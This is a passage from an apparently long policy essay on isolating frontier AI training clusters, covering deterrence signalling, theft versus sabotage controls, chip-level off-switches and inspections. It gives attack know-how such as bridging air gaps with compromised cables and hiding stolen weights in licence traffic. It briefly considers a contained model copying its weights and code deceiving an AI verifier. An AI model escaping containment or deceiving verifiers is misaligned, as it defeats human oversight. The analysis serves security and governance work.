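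A rival could also learn something from how suddenly a developer isolates its cluster. SL5 buildings and hardware take years to prepare, so a rival would expect to see a cautious developer preparing long before it disconnected anything. If a developer abruptly disconnected an ordinary data centre, it would seem to be in a hurry, perhaps because it was starting a breakout or had just discovered an intruder. A rival whose own spies had lost their access that week would have good reason to suspect that the developer had discovered them.

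Isolation is most worrying when it begins at the start of automated AI research, but cautious developers may wait until then too. If 70% of isolated breakout projects and 50% of isolated cautious ones disconnected at that point, this timing would raise the rival's estimate only from 23% to 29%. If most cautious developers isolated earlier and only 10% waited until then, the same timing would raise it to 68%. Developers could therefore look less threatening by isolating before they automate their research, at least until breakout projects did the same.

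A rival who noticed all three signs should be careful about combining them, because a laboratory that activated SL5 at its main site as it began automated research might show all three for that one innocent reason. If each sign is twice as likely in a breakout as otherwise, three independent signs would raise the estimated probability of a breakout from 23% to 70%. If the three always occurred together, they would count as one piece of evidence and raise it only to 37%.

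Jervis warns that states tend to misread each other in these situations because they underestimate how threatening they look to each other. A government that sees its sabotage plans as a reasonable precaution may not realise that these plans led its rival to disconnect the cluster.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

A rival that can't tell from outside why a cluster is air-gapped may try to break in. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains why this is dangerous. A state that wants the option of a damaging, targeted cyberattack usually has to enter the target network well in advance to study it and adapt its tools. States also break into networks defensively, to learn what an adversary is planning, and the victim has great difficulty telling the two kinds of intrusion apart.

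In one of Buchanan's examples, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, broke into five computers from which Chinese hackers were launching operations. It obtained the hackers' new tools and information about their future targets, and used what it learned to protect American networks. Buchanan considers this defensive, but thinks the victim of such an intrusion is unlikely to see it that way. He also points out that attacks that wiped the computers of Sony and other companies needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

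A rival investigating an AI cluster would have the same problem. It would want to see training plans, code and test results to find out whether the project is a breakout, but a saboteur would want them too. If the developer discovered the intrusion, it would probably assume that the rival was preparing sabotage and isolate the cluster further. The rival might then take this as more evidence of a breakout.

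An air gap makes the investigation look more hostile. The rival can no longer read the developer's files remotely, so it may have to recruit an employee or tamper with equipment, as a saboteur would. The prospect of an air gap also encourages the rival to break in before the cluster is isolated. It might plant software there without having decided how to use it, but the developer couldn't know that.

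Some scholars think Buchanan exaggerates the risk of escalation. Jon Lindsay argues in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (2018), a discussion of Buchanan's book by Nye, Kollars and colleagues, that cyber operations may even moderate conflict. Leaders may avoid them early in a crisis because they seem too provocative, and later because military force seems more effective. Hacking also gives states a way to compete below the level of war. This argument is less reassuring for an air-gapped cluster, because isolation blocks much of the hacking and leaves rivals with physical options.

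Rebecca Slayton challenges the assumption that attackers generally have the advantage in cyberspace, and argues that the balance depends on the particular adversaries. This suggests that the owner of a well-isolated cluster could respond calmly to an intrusion, because the intruder would still find it hard to do much damage. Nina Kollars adds that victims are often unsure whether a government was behind an attack, which may make them slower to retaliate. They would have less doubt if the attacker had crossed an air gap, because that takes more effort.

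### Signals that a breakout state would not copy

The owner of the cluster could explain why it is isolated, but Patell and Guest point out that private assurances are so easy to give that an aggressive state would offer them too. They think regular diplomatic contact provides some evidence of a government's intentions, but not enough by itself.

A costly signal is an action that is expensive enough to reveal something about the state taking it. Patell and Guest use four kinds, which differ in when the state pays and whether the payment depends on its later behaviour:

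- Sunk costs: the state pays now, whatever it does later.
- Instalment costs: it pays later, again whatever it does.
- Tying hands: it pays later, but only if it breaks its commitment.
- Reducible costs: it pays now and can recover some of the money by behaving as promised.

Sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to any state, and that a successful breakout is worth a further 100 to a state that wants one. A cautious state would pay up to 20 to reassure its rivals, while a breakout state would pay up to 120. The breakout state would therefore match any payment the cautious state would make. A state that paid 50 would reveal that it wanted a breakout. Instalment costs have the same weakness, because a breakout state would keep paying until it no longer needed to.

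Tying hands could work if a state would lose more than 100 by breaking its commitment. It would probably lose less than that by breaking a public promise, because a dominant state may be able to ignore its reputation abroad, and voters at home may not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains by it.

Reducible costs look more promising. A state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it used AI to threaten another country's survival. In the example, a deposit of more than 100 would deter a breakout state but cost a cautious one almost nothing, because it would get the deposit back. But a breakout might make the state so rich that it no longer cared about the deposit. The assets would also have to be held where even a dominant state could not seize them.

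An air gap is partly a reducible cost, meaning an upfront cost that a state recovers to some extent if a particular outcome occurs. The standard example is building bomb shelters, which shows that a state is prepared to fight because shelters are most useful if war comes. Similarly, an air gap is most useful to a state that expects sabotage. A breakout state has more reason to expect sabotage, so an air gap is evidence for a breakout rather than against one.

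Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it impossible for a state to use AI against others' survival. For example, the state might build models that lack certain dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse. Rivals would also need to be sure that no other powerful models existed in secret. An air gap makes all of this harder for rivals to check.

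The future gains from a breakout weaken most of these signals, because a state planning one has to behave well only until it succeeds. A more informative signal would make the breakout itself less likely to succeed. For example, a state could leave its rivals some way to observe or interrupt training. A state planning a breakout would jeopardize it by doing the same, while a cautious state would risk less because its rivals would have less reason to interfere. Patell and Guest note that reassurance may only need to last until rivals catch up or gain some other advantage. However, a developer is unlikely to accept such an arrangement if it also lets thieves take the weights.

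## Whether a network can block theft and still leave sabotage possible

A developer might accept leaving its cluster open to sabotage if a rival could halt the training run but not copy the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how AI projects could be "exposed to sabotage by the right actors", with security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. It leaves the question open. The answer depends partly on which security controls are used, since some stop data from leaving, some stop interference, and some do both.

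### What each control does

| Control | Effect on theft of the weights | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | Slows it to months or years | Almost none |
| Inward-only diode | Blocks it on that link | Lets harmful files and commands in, but no replies out |
| Outward-only diode | Lets weights out unless something limits the volume | Blocks files and commands on that link |
| Full air gap | Blocks remote theft | Blocks remote interference with the computers |
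| Signed code | Makes copying harder for an intruder | Blocks unapproved programs |
| Screening of incoming data | May catch a thief's tools | Catches some harmful data |
| Offline checkpoints | Add copies that a thief could take | Limit how much work is lost |
| Separate cooling and power controls | Little | Prevent a remote shutdown through the building |
| Emission shielding | Blocks leaks by radio and power line | Little, except against hidden radio devices |

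An outbound limit holds back terabytes of weights but not the small incoming file that a saboteur needs.

A data diode's effect depends on which way it points. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, says diodes force a network to have separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, so an attacker can't easily break in and take information out by the same route.

A data diode that only lets data in stops the weights from leaving over the network, but a saboteur can still send in a harmful file and follow it with commands. The saboteur can therefore choose when to attack, try again and call off the attack, all of which are difficult across an air gap. The saboteur gets no reply, so they have to judge the results from outside.

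An outward-only diode stops anything harmful from coming in through it, but a program that a supplier or employee had already planted could use it to send out the weights continuously. Most clusters need data to flow both ways. An owner who installs one diode for each direction still has to limit the outgoing data and screen the incoming data.

A full air gap blocks both remote thieves and remote saboteurs, so they have to use physical media instead. The owner can still treat imports and exports differently. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to scan manually imported data for malicious content, and to have a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer, authorise exports from secret systems. An air gap with strict export checks and careless import checks would protect better against theft than against sabotage.

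Compromised equipment can also bridge the air gap. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's study of model weights, describes a $180 USB cable that hides a small wireless device. Once someone plugs the cable into an isolated computer, an attacker can control that computer remotely. Emission shielding helps by blocking radio signals from the hidden device as well as from the computer itself. Otherwise it does little against sabotage, because the leaks it prevents are useful only to someone who wants information.

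Requiring signed code hampers both thieves and saboteurs, because neither can run a program that the owner hasn't approved. The safeguard fails if an attacker can get harmful code approved. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers who probably worked for Russian intelligence put a backdoor in a software company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. The malware waited about two weeks and then contacted the hackers for instructions. It couldn't have contacted them from an isolated cluster, so the method would be much less useful to a thief there, but a saboteur could write the instructions into the program beforehand.

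Screening data mainly protects against sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues require it in their SL5 draft and also want developers to record which version of the detection software checked each piece of data. Staff can then recheck old data when the software improves. If they find something harmful, they can work out which checkpoints were saved before it arrived.

Offline checkpoints help against sabotage but give a thief more copies to steal. Encrypting them makes them less useful to the thief, but a saboteur can then make them unusable just by destroying the key.

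Keeping cooling and power controls separate prevents a saboteur from using them to shut down the cluster. It does little against theft if the building's systems have no link to the computers. But if those systems share the network that staff use to manage the servers, an intruder in the cooling plant may be able to reach the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a break-in to the management network can spread across a whole cluster.

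### How far designers already separate the two aims

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues offers the clearest evidence that designers can treat theft and sabotage separately. Its building requirements vary with the threat. One set of rules covers theft of weights and encryption keys, and another also covers sabotage, theft of algorithms, and threats from autonomous AI. A developer that wants to keep its algorithms secret, as most leading developers probably do, would therefore adopt the rules against sabotage too.

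The rest of the draft treats confidentiality, integrity and availability together, and sets the same network rules whichever threat most worries the developer. Some provisions favour confidentiality where the goals conflict. Chips that detect tampering may erase their sensitive data, which hinders a thief but could give a saboteur a way to destroy work. The draft also proposes encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to keep a link running when a device fails.

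Other designers divide the problem differently. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of the standard's controls, has a baseline and optional additions for developers who distrust their construction firms or regard AI models as an insider threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its algorithmic insights. In their design for a data centre that could keep out state attackers, Comer and Young treated availability as a separate choice and accepted intermittent service.

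None of these designers meant to leave sabotage possible, and designs increasingly aim to prevent both theft and sabotage. In the Institute for Progress proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo now wants RAND's highest security level to protect against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

### Two clusters compared

Suppose two clusters are each 60 days into a 100-day training run, and each holds 2 terabytes of model weights. The first, the capped cluster, can send out only 1 kilobit per second. It screens incoming data and keeps its checkpoints on its own storage, and a supplier maintains its cooling over the internet. The second, the sealed cluster, has a full air gap and its own cooling and power controls with no outside connection. Its staff copy a checkpoint to offline storage every week. If an attack stops either cluster, repairs take ten days.

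| Attack | Capped cluster | Sealed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights over the network | Five years, even with 100-fold compression | Impossible |
| Stealing a one-page description of a new method | 24 seconds | Somebody has to carry it out or remember it |
| Stealing the weights with an insider's help | One drive from the cluster | One drive from the cluster or the backup store |
| Stopping the cooling remotely | Ten days lost | Impossible |
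| Wiping every checkpoint on the cluster | 70 days lost | Up to 17 days lost |

The two clusters protect the weights about equally well. A remote thief would need 507 years to take them uncompressed from the capped cluster, and the model would be obsolete long before even the compressed copy was complete. Insiders may be a greater danger at the sealed cluster, because its backups give them a second place to steal from. The capped cluster is much worse at protecting secrets that fit in small files, since it can send out about 3,600 pages of text a day.

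The saboteur does much better against the capped cluster. They could stop the cooling without access to the computers, but to wipe the checkpoints they would have to get a harmful program onto the computers, past the screening and the rules on signed code. At the sealed cluster, somebody would have to carry that program in, and the offline copies would limit the damage.

So a network can block the theft of weights and still leave sabotage possible, but it is less clear how much this would help deterrence. In the earlier model of denial, suppose the rival has a 40% chance of sabotaging the capped cluster and a 10% chance of sabotaging the sealed one. To deter the owner, the rival needs a 56% chance of ordering a strike after failed sabotage if the cluster is capped, and a 74% chance if it is sealed. But these figures assume that sabotage ends the project, and a 70-day delay would do little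 to deter a state that was a year ahead.

### Objections to a deliberate weakness

Thieves and saboteurs usually both start by gaining access. Nevo's list of attack methods includes stolen passwords, outdated software, bribed employees and compromised suppliers, all of which can enable either theft or sabotage. An owner who leaves a way in for saboteurs therefore also makes theft easier.

The best argument that a network can block theft and still leave sabotage possible is that the two attacks differ in their last step, and a hardware cap still keeps the weights from leaving after an intruder gets in. The owner could also put the weakness somewhere that doesn't lead to the weights. For example, an intruder in a cooling plant with its own network can stop the cluster but is no closer to the model. However, the owner in the example loses only ten days to this kind of attack, and the attack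 that would take 70 days to recover from requires the access a thief would want.

Criminals and third countries could also use an opening left for sabotage. A gang might threaten to shut down the cluster unless the owner paid. A third country might sabotage the cluster and let the owner blame its main rival, perhaps starting the conflict that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Criminals might be unable to use an opening that requires resources only a major power has, such as agents inside a chip supplier or a large stock of unreported software flaws. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and organisations with a presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. Criminals have no comparable supply. The owner could also recover from sabotage by criminals more easily than from theft. But AI is making attackers with few resources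 more capable, so they may eventually be able to use an opening that only a state can use today. A third country with equally good hackers could also use it.

The owner could also close the opening for sabotage just before a breakout, when the rival most needs it. At the capped cluster, staff could unplug the incoming link in minutes and copy the checkpoints to drives within a day. They could take the cooling plant off the internet once someone was on site to run it. The SL5 measures that take years, such as shielded buildings and new chip features, would be weaker evidence to a rival that the opening was about to close, because an owner might want them only to prevent theft.

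A more durable arrangement would rely on weaknesses that the owner can't fix quickly, such as a building above ground or dependence on an outside power supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. But such a ban would mainly preserve the option of a physical attack, which supporters of cyber sabotage hope to avoid. The paper also raises the possibility that each side will use up its methods of sabotage while the other improves its defences. This is the most serious objection, because even an honest owner would repair a weakness that an attack had exposed.

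Some developers may want a full air gap to contain a dangerous model. A limit on outgoing data would stop such a model from copying its weights elsewhere, but 3,600 pages a day is enough to send instructions to an accomplice or attack another computer. An inward-only diode would block all outgoing data but still let a rival's files in. Staff would have to carry the results out by hand, as they would with an air gap.

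The incoming path would still be a risk, because somebody outside could use it to send the model instructions. Sabotage might also damage the safeguards that keep the model under control. Poisoned training data or corrupted weights could make a dangerous model less predictable, whereas stopping the cooling or power would halt it. A rival who feared an accident as much as a breakout would therefore have good reason to target the cooling or power instead.

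A government also seems unlikely to knowingly leave its most important AI project exposed. Nevo wants American intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command to test strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unreported software flaws and physical break-ins, and to require rapid repairs. To keep sabotage possible, a government that followed this advice would have to tell its testers to ignore a vulnerability they had found.

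Governments have accepted vulnerability before, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but only when their rivals did the same. A weakness can also persist without anyone choosing it. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they bear only a fraction of the harm from an attack and fear falling behind competitors who spend less. He proposes developing the tools for SL5 now, but not necessarily using them all right away. This might leave clusters open to sabotage for years without any government having to defend leaving them that way. But a rival can rely less on the weakness if the owner is prepared to fix it.

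### Joint off-switches

Rivals could instead agree on a way to stop each other's clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues mention in passing that "joint off-switches" could help to stabilise MAIM, alongside espionage, verification and sabotage, but they don't explain how the switches would work.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut off AI, because powerful systems run across many computers. An isolated training cluster is easier to shut off, since its owner intends to keep the model inside.

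The simplest method is to cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that outsiders could check whether a data centre was off by measuring its power draw, if they also knew about its backup generators. If only some of the servers had to stop, cameras or inspectors could confirm that staff had unplugged them. These checks would show that an owner had stopped, but they couldn't force an unwilling owner to stop.

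Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the switch into the chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some operation that the chip can't do without. The chip would work only while somebody kept renewing its permission:

1. Each block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
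2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on, so even a brief power cut would leave the cluster waiting for new licences. To get around the switch, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

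The effect on deterrence depends on who holds the keys. If *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *t* signatures, then *n* − *t* + 1 refusals stop the chips. If the United States and China both had to sign every licence, either could stop the other's cluster by refusing. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips and the switch would deter nobody. With five parties and three required signatures, neither country could stop the other unless two more parties also refused. This would make it harder to abuse the switch for commercial advantage, but a country that feared a breakout might not want to depend on other countries' votes.

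A joint switch would have several advantages over a tolerated weakness. The rival wouldn't need a way into the cluster, and could end the stoppage by issuing licences again. Both sides could test the switch in advance, so the owner would know the threat was real. In the model of denial, if both sides thought refusing licences had a 70% chance of stopping the project, the rival wouldn't need to threaten a strike.

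The switch could work across an air gap, but it might require sending out a lot of data. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block sends a 16-byte number as a request twice a day. The requests would total 3.2 gigabytes a day, about 300 times what the capped cluster can send. Staff could carry them out on drives, which Petrie suggests as an emergency measure.

A thief might disguise stolen weights as these requests, because both can look like random numbers. The rival, as an authoriser, would then receive the weights directly. But any block whose real number didn't reach the authoriser would get no licence and stop. Replacing the requests from 1% of the chips could let out 32 megabytes a day, but would put a thousand chips out of use. At that rate, even a model compressed a hundredfold would take about 20 months to steal.

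Longer licences would reduce the traffic but make the switch slower. Petrie suggests licences could last for days, so a broken connection doesn't interrupt legitimate work. But an owner who began a breakout just after a renewal could continue until the licence ran out. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automated research speeds up AI development tenfold. A one-week licence would then allow the equivalent of ten weeks' progress.

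The owner would also be a stronger opponent than the one Petrie mainly considers, a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie treats a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious case, but in a joint arrangement every owner might be such a state, and some would also design or manufacture the chips. The rival might suspect the owner of leaving some operations outside the blocks' control, and the owner might suspect that the blocks hid a way to steal data. Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips.

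The keys would also be an attractive target. A thief who stole enough of them could license any chip. Destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently, so a third country that did this could sabotage every cluster under the agreement at once. Petrie's countermeasures include storing backup keys in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

These switches don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design, and replacing those already in use takes longer. Petrie earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware in existing chips, which would be faster to introduce but easier to defeat with physical access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar system in which a national regulator or treaty body would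 set a computing budget for chips and issue licences. It identifies forged licences as a key risk.

States would also have to keep the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break treaties that were not backed by a threat of force, so a joint switch would probably supplement sabotage rather than replace it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a balance of sabotage threats could come to resemble a global off-switch if states monitored each other closely and dismantled some of their AI infrastructure. But a state that could stop its rival's declared cluster would still need to know whether the rival had an undeclared one whose chips needed no licence.

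## Declaring and inspecting an isolated network

An owner who wants to reassure a rival could declare its isolated cluster, describe the network's connections, and let inspectors check the description. The rival could then judge whether the owner had protected the cluster only against theft of the weights or also against sabotage. But the same description would help anyone planning an attack.

### What to declare

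A useful declaration would list the network's outside links, with the direction and capacity of each, and describe how the building's controls are connected, how checkpoints are stored, and any later changes. The table shows roughly what the owners of the capped and sealed clusters compared earlier would declare.

| Item | Capped cluster | Sealed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Outside links | One incoming, one outgoing | None |
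| Capacity | 1 kilobit per second out, no limit in | Only what staff carry on drives |
| Cooling and power controls | A supplier maintains the cooling over the internet | No outside connection |
| Checkpoints | On the cluster's own storage | Also copied to offline storage every week |
| Changes | Notice of any new link, limit or backup | The same, plus any change in the use of drives |

A rival could work out from the capped cluster's entries that stealing the weights remotely would take years, but that a saboteur could try to attack through the incoming link or the cooling plant. Neither a thief nor a saboteur could get into the sealed cluster remotely. The declaration would therefore show which protections were in place, but not why the owner wanted them.

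An entry of "none" under outside links can be misleading, because drives can carry as much data as a fast link. The owner should therefore declare drives as well as cables. The checkpoint entry helps a rival estimate how much work an attack would destroy, but it also shows a thief how many copies exist. An owner might give the number and age of the copies and leave out their addresses.

A false declaration costs almost nothing to write, so a rival would learn little from one that nobody could check.

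### How the IAEA checks nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have worked from declarations like this for decades. Governments describe the design of their nuclear plants to the IAEA on standard forms, and inspectors visit to compare each plant with its description. The stated purposes of the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for reactors are to collect the design information the agency needs and to give its inspectors a checklist. *Spent Fuel Encapsulation Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), a form from the British nuclear regulator ONR, starts with simple questions about a plant's location, owner, operator, main features and purpose. Even so, it is headed "highly confidential", and the sender must get a signature for it.

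*Facility information and verification*, a rule of the US nuclear regulator (NRC), requires private companies that hold or want a reactor licence to complete the form on request and let the IAEA verify it. A government could use a similar rule to bring private AI laboratories into an agreement.

The IAEA's agreement with Iran requires the agency to check the findings of Iran's own accounting system with independent measurements and observations. For an AI cluster, the owner's network logs would correspond to Iran's accounts, and inspectors would need their own way of measuring the traffic.

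The IAEA also had to change its rules on when countries must report new facilities. As Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains, the 1976 version normally required a report at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. This gave the agency too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s it began asking for a report as soon as a country decided to build. Iran accepted the stricter rule in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret plant at Natanz, but announced in March 2007 that it was returning to the old one. World Nuclear News' *UN deadline passes, Iran presses on* reported that this reversal hampered the IAEA's attempts to verify the design of a reactor at Arak. Iran agreed to the stricter rule again in 2015, according to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*.

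The stricter rule would suit the parts of an isolated cluster that take a long time to build, such as shielded rooms or an underground data centre. If owners gave notice when they decided to build them, rivals would have years to ask about them, and a later disconnection would surprise rivals less.

Staff can change a network within hours by plugging in a cable, removing one or altering a limit, whereas rebuilding part of a reactor takes months. If inspectors came on one random day in every 30, they would have about a 3% chance of seeing a forbidden link that existed for a single day. If they came on a fixed date each month, the owner could connect the link just after they left and use it for nearly 30 days. Checking a network therefore requires seals, cameras or sensors that keep working between visits.

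*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, partly because software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Baker, one of the researchers Hatz covers, replies that the problem may be manageable if inspectors focus on hardware such as chips. The edge of a network is also hardware, and inspectors can find a cable or a data diode without understanding any code. The objection about software applies much more strongly if inspectors also want to know what the cluster is computing.

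Inspectors also can't check a cluster nobody has told them about, just as they couldn't check Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while it was secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the major powers start tracking the location of all AI chips early, which would make it harder to assemble a secret data centre later.

### What an inspection gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections must meet two conditions that often conflict: inspectors must learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

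In their model, one state could arm in secret and another rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement if

[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × W − C

Here s is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, d is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and R is the reward the state loses when the agreement collapses. W is the value of success compared with being caught, and C is the cost of trying. The left side includes s because the new weapon soon becomes obvious, so success also ends the agreement.

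For an AI cluster, secret arming would be a breakout behind the air gap. With invented values of s = 0.2, R = 30, W = 100 and C = 5, inspectors would need at least a 37.5% chance of detecting the attempt. If the prize, W, were 150, they would need 79%. Suppose any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal so much about the cluster that the rival would rather attack it. The two states could then reach an agreement if W were 100, but not if it were 150. A larger prize therefore increases the need for inspection and makes an acceptable inspection harder to design.

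Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Most of the obstructed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

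Hendrycks and Khoja recommend inferring that a state has belligerent intentions if it hardens its project and refuses transparency. Iraq's case is a reason for caution about that inference, because Iraq refused inspections out of fear of the state that wanted them. An owner whose rival is openly preparing to sabotage its cluster would have a similar reason to refuse.

Inspections can also give a saboteur feedback, as the IAEA's centrifuge counts did at Natanz, so inspectors shouldn't publish the number of working chips in a cluster. A laboratory with a leaky air gap might also refuse inspections to hide its weakness. Britain resisted them between the world wars because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

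An owner who had paid for an air gap is unlikely to give a rival a map of the network voluntarily, even though under MAIM sharing it could seem like an advantage because it would make the threat of sabotage more credible. A third country could also steal the map.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited what inspections revealed under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for missile factory exits that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Network inspectors could similarly confirm that no outgoing link exceeded an agreed speed without recording the make of the device that limited it.

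Coe and Vaynman also consider a third party that would see everything and report only whether the state had complied. This would avoid the conflict in principle, but each side would have to trust that the third party was impartial and that no foreign intelligence service had infiltrated it.

### How isolated clusters compare with other technologies

The technology determines how much inspectors need to see and how much else they learn. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

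The prospects for agreement are worst when both problems occur together, as with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since about 1970. Of these five, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

Nuclear technology is also hard to classify as civilian or military, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But it has few uses and is usually kept apart from everything else, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but mentioned no wider danger to security. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow and give it less reason to attack.

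Vaynman and Volpe place AI among the technologies that are hardest to control by agreement, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose too much. An isolated cluster is hard to classify, since a cautious laboratory and a breakout project may use the same chips in the same kind of building, and staff can change what the chips are doing within hours. Inspecting the cluster's boundary would expose relatively little, because the cluster, like a nuclear plant, stands apart and has few outside connections. Inspecting the code inside could reveal methods that the owner uses in all its commercial and military AI. States might therefore accept inspections of the boundary long before they accept inspections of the computing.

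A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Laboratories could similarly agree on a standard design for clusters that need protection only from theft, with limited outbound links and ordinary cooling. A cluster that departed from the standard would attract more attention.

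### An inspection, step by step

An inspection could start at the outer wall and move inward, with each step revealing more and requiring more access. The last column of the table matters because an instrument that sends its readings out is a connection to the outside.

| Step | What it establishes | What it can miss | Does it breach the air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing cables | Which links exist that day | Hidden radios and later changes | No, if nobody brings in electronics |
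| Testing diodes and caps | The direction and top speed of each link | Devices that behave differently after the test | Temporarily, if test equipment connects to the network |
| Network taps | What the machines send one another | Traffic that bypasses the tap | Yes, if the recordings leave over a link |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the records are true | Work that nobody recorded | Yes, if the second cluster is outside |
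| Verdict-only reports | Whether the owner kept to the agreed rule | Anything outside the rule, or a faulty verifier | Only by the few bits in each report |

Inspectors can concentrate on the places where cables, pipes and people pass through the outer wall, instead of following every cable in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The radio shielding described in the SL5 draft would help them find undeclared holes, because they could measure the signals leaking through.

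To check a cap on outgoing data, inspectors could have staff send as much data as possible from inside and count what arrives outside. To check a data diode, they could try to send data through it in the blocked direction. The owner would worry that the inspectors' equipment carried malware, since contractors' laptops carried Stuxnet into Natanz, and the inspectors would suspect that the owner had rigged any meter it supplied. The inspectors could bring ten identical meters and let the owner pick nine at random to take apart. If one of the ten contained something harmful, the owner would have a 90% chance of picking it. The inspectors could use the remaining meter and then leave it on site so that it couldn't carry data out.

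A network tap copies the traffic between groups of chips for analysis. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two groups have already built prototypes with physical taps. A tap is the most revealing instrument in the table and also the most dangerous, because anyone who controlled it might be able to copy the weights as they moved between machines. The recordings would therefore have to stay inside the boundary, under the control of both sides.

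The recordings also need checking, because the owner could falsify them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe a system that logs the inputs and outputs of a running model and repeats the work on another cluster to check that the outputs match. For training, inspectors could start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps, and check whether they reach the next one. If the owner had falsified 1% of the records, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false record, and 300 would have a 95% chance. Small numerical differences between machines would make some accurate records look false, as they do in the search for stolen weights.

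The second cluster also needs the weights, which creates another copy for a thief to steal. It would have to be inside the air gap, but in a part of the building where the owner couldn't tamper with it alone. It could only check recorded work, so inspectors would have to compare that work with the first cluster's power use or total capacity to find out whether some of the chips were doing something else.

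A report that gave only a verdict would release very little information. One yes-or-no answer a week is 52 bits a year, so a thief who controlled the answers would need about five years to send out one 256-bit encryption key. At that rate, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take around 300 billion years. The reports would have to come at fixed times, because a thief could otherwise hide more information in the timing.

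Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out these inspections. An AI verifier would analyse the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. They think this would be harder for human inspectors, who can't avoid learning secrets and might leak them. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

An AI verifier could greatly reduce the conflict between transparency and security, but only if both sides trusted it. The verifier would read the owner's most secret code, so if the rival had supplied or tampered with it, the rival would have an agent inside the cluster that could observe the project and choose when to sabotage it. If the owner had supplied it, the rival would suspect that it had been trained to overlook a breakout. The two sides could build the verifier together and erase it after each visit,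 but they would also have to ensure that the code under inspection couldn't deceive it.

### Limits on traffic inside the cluster

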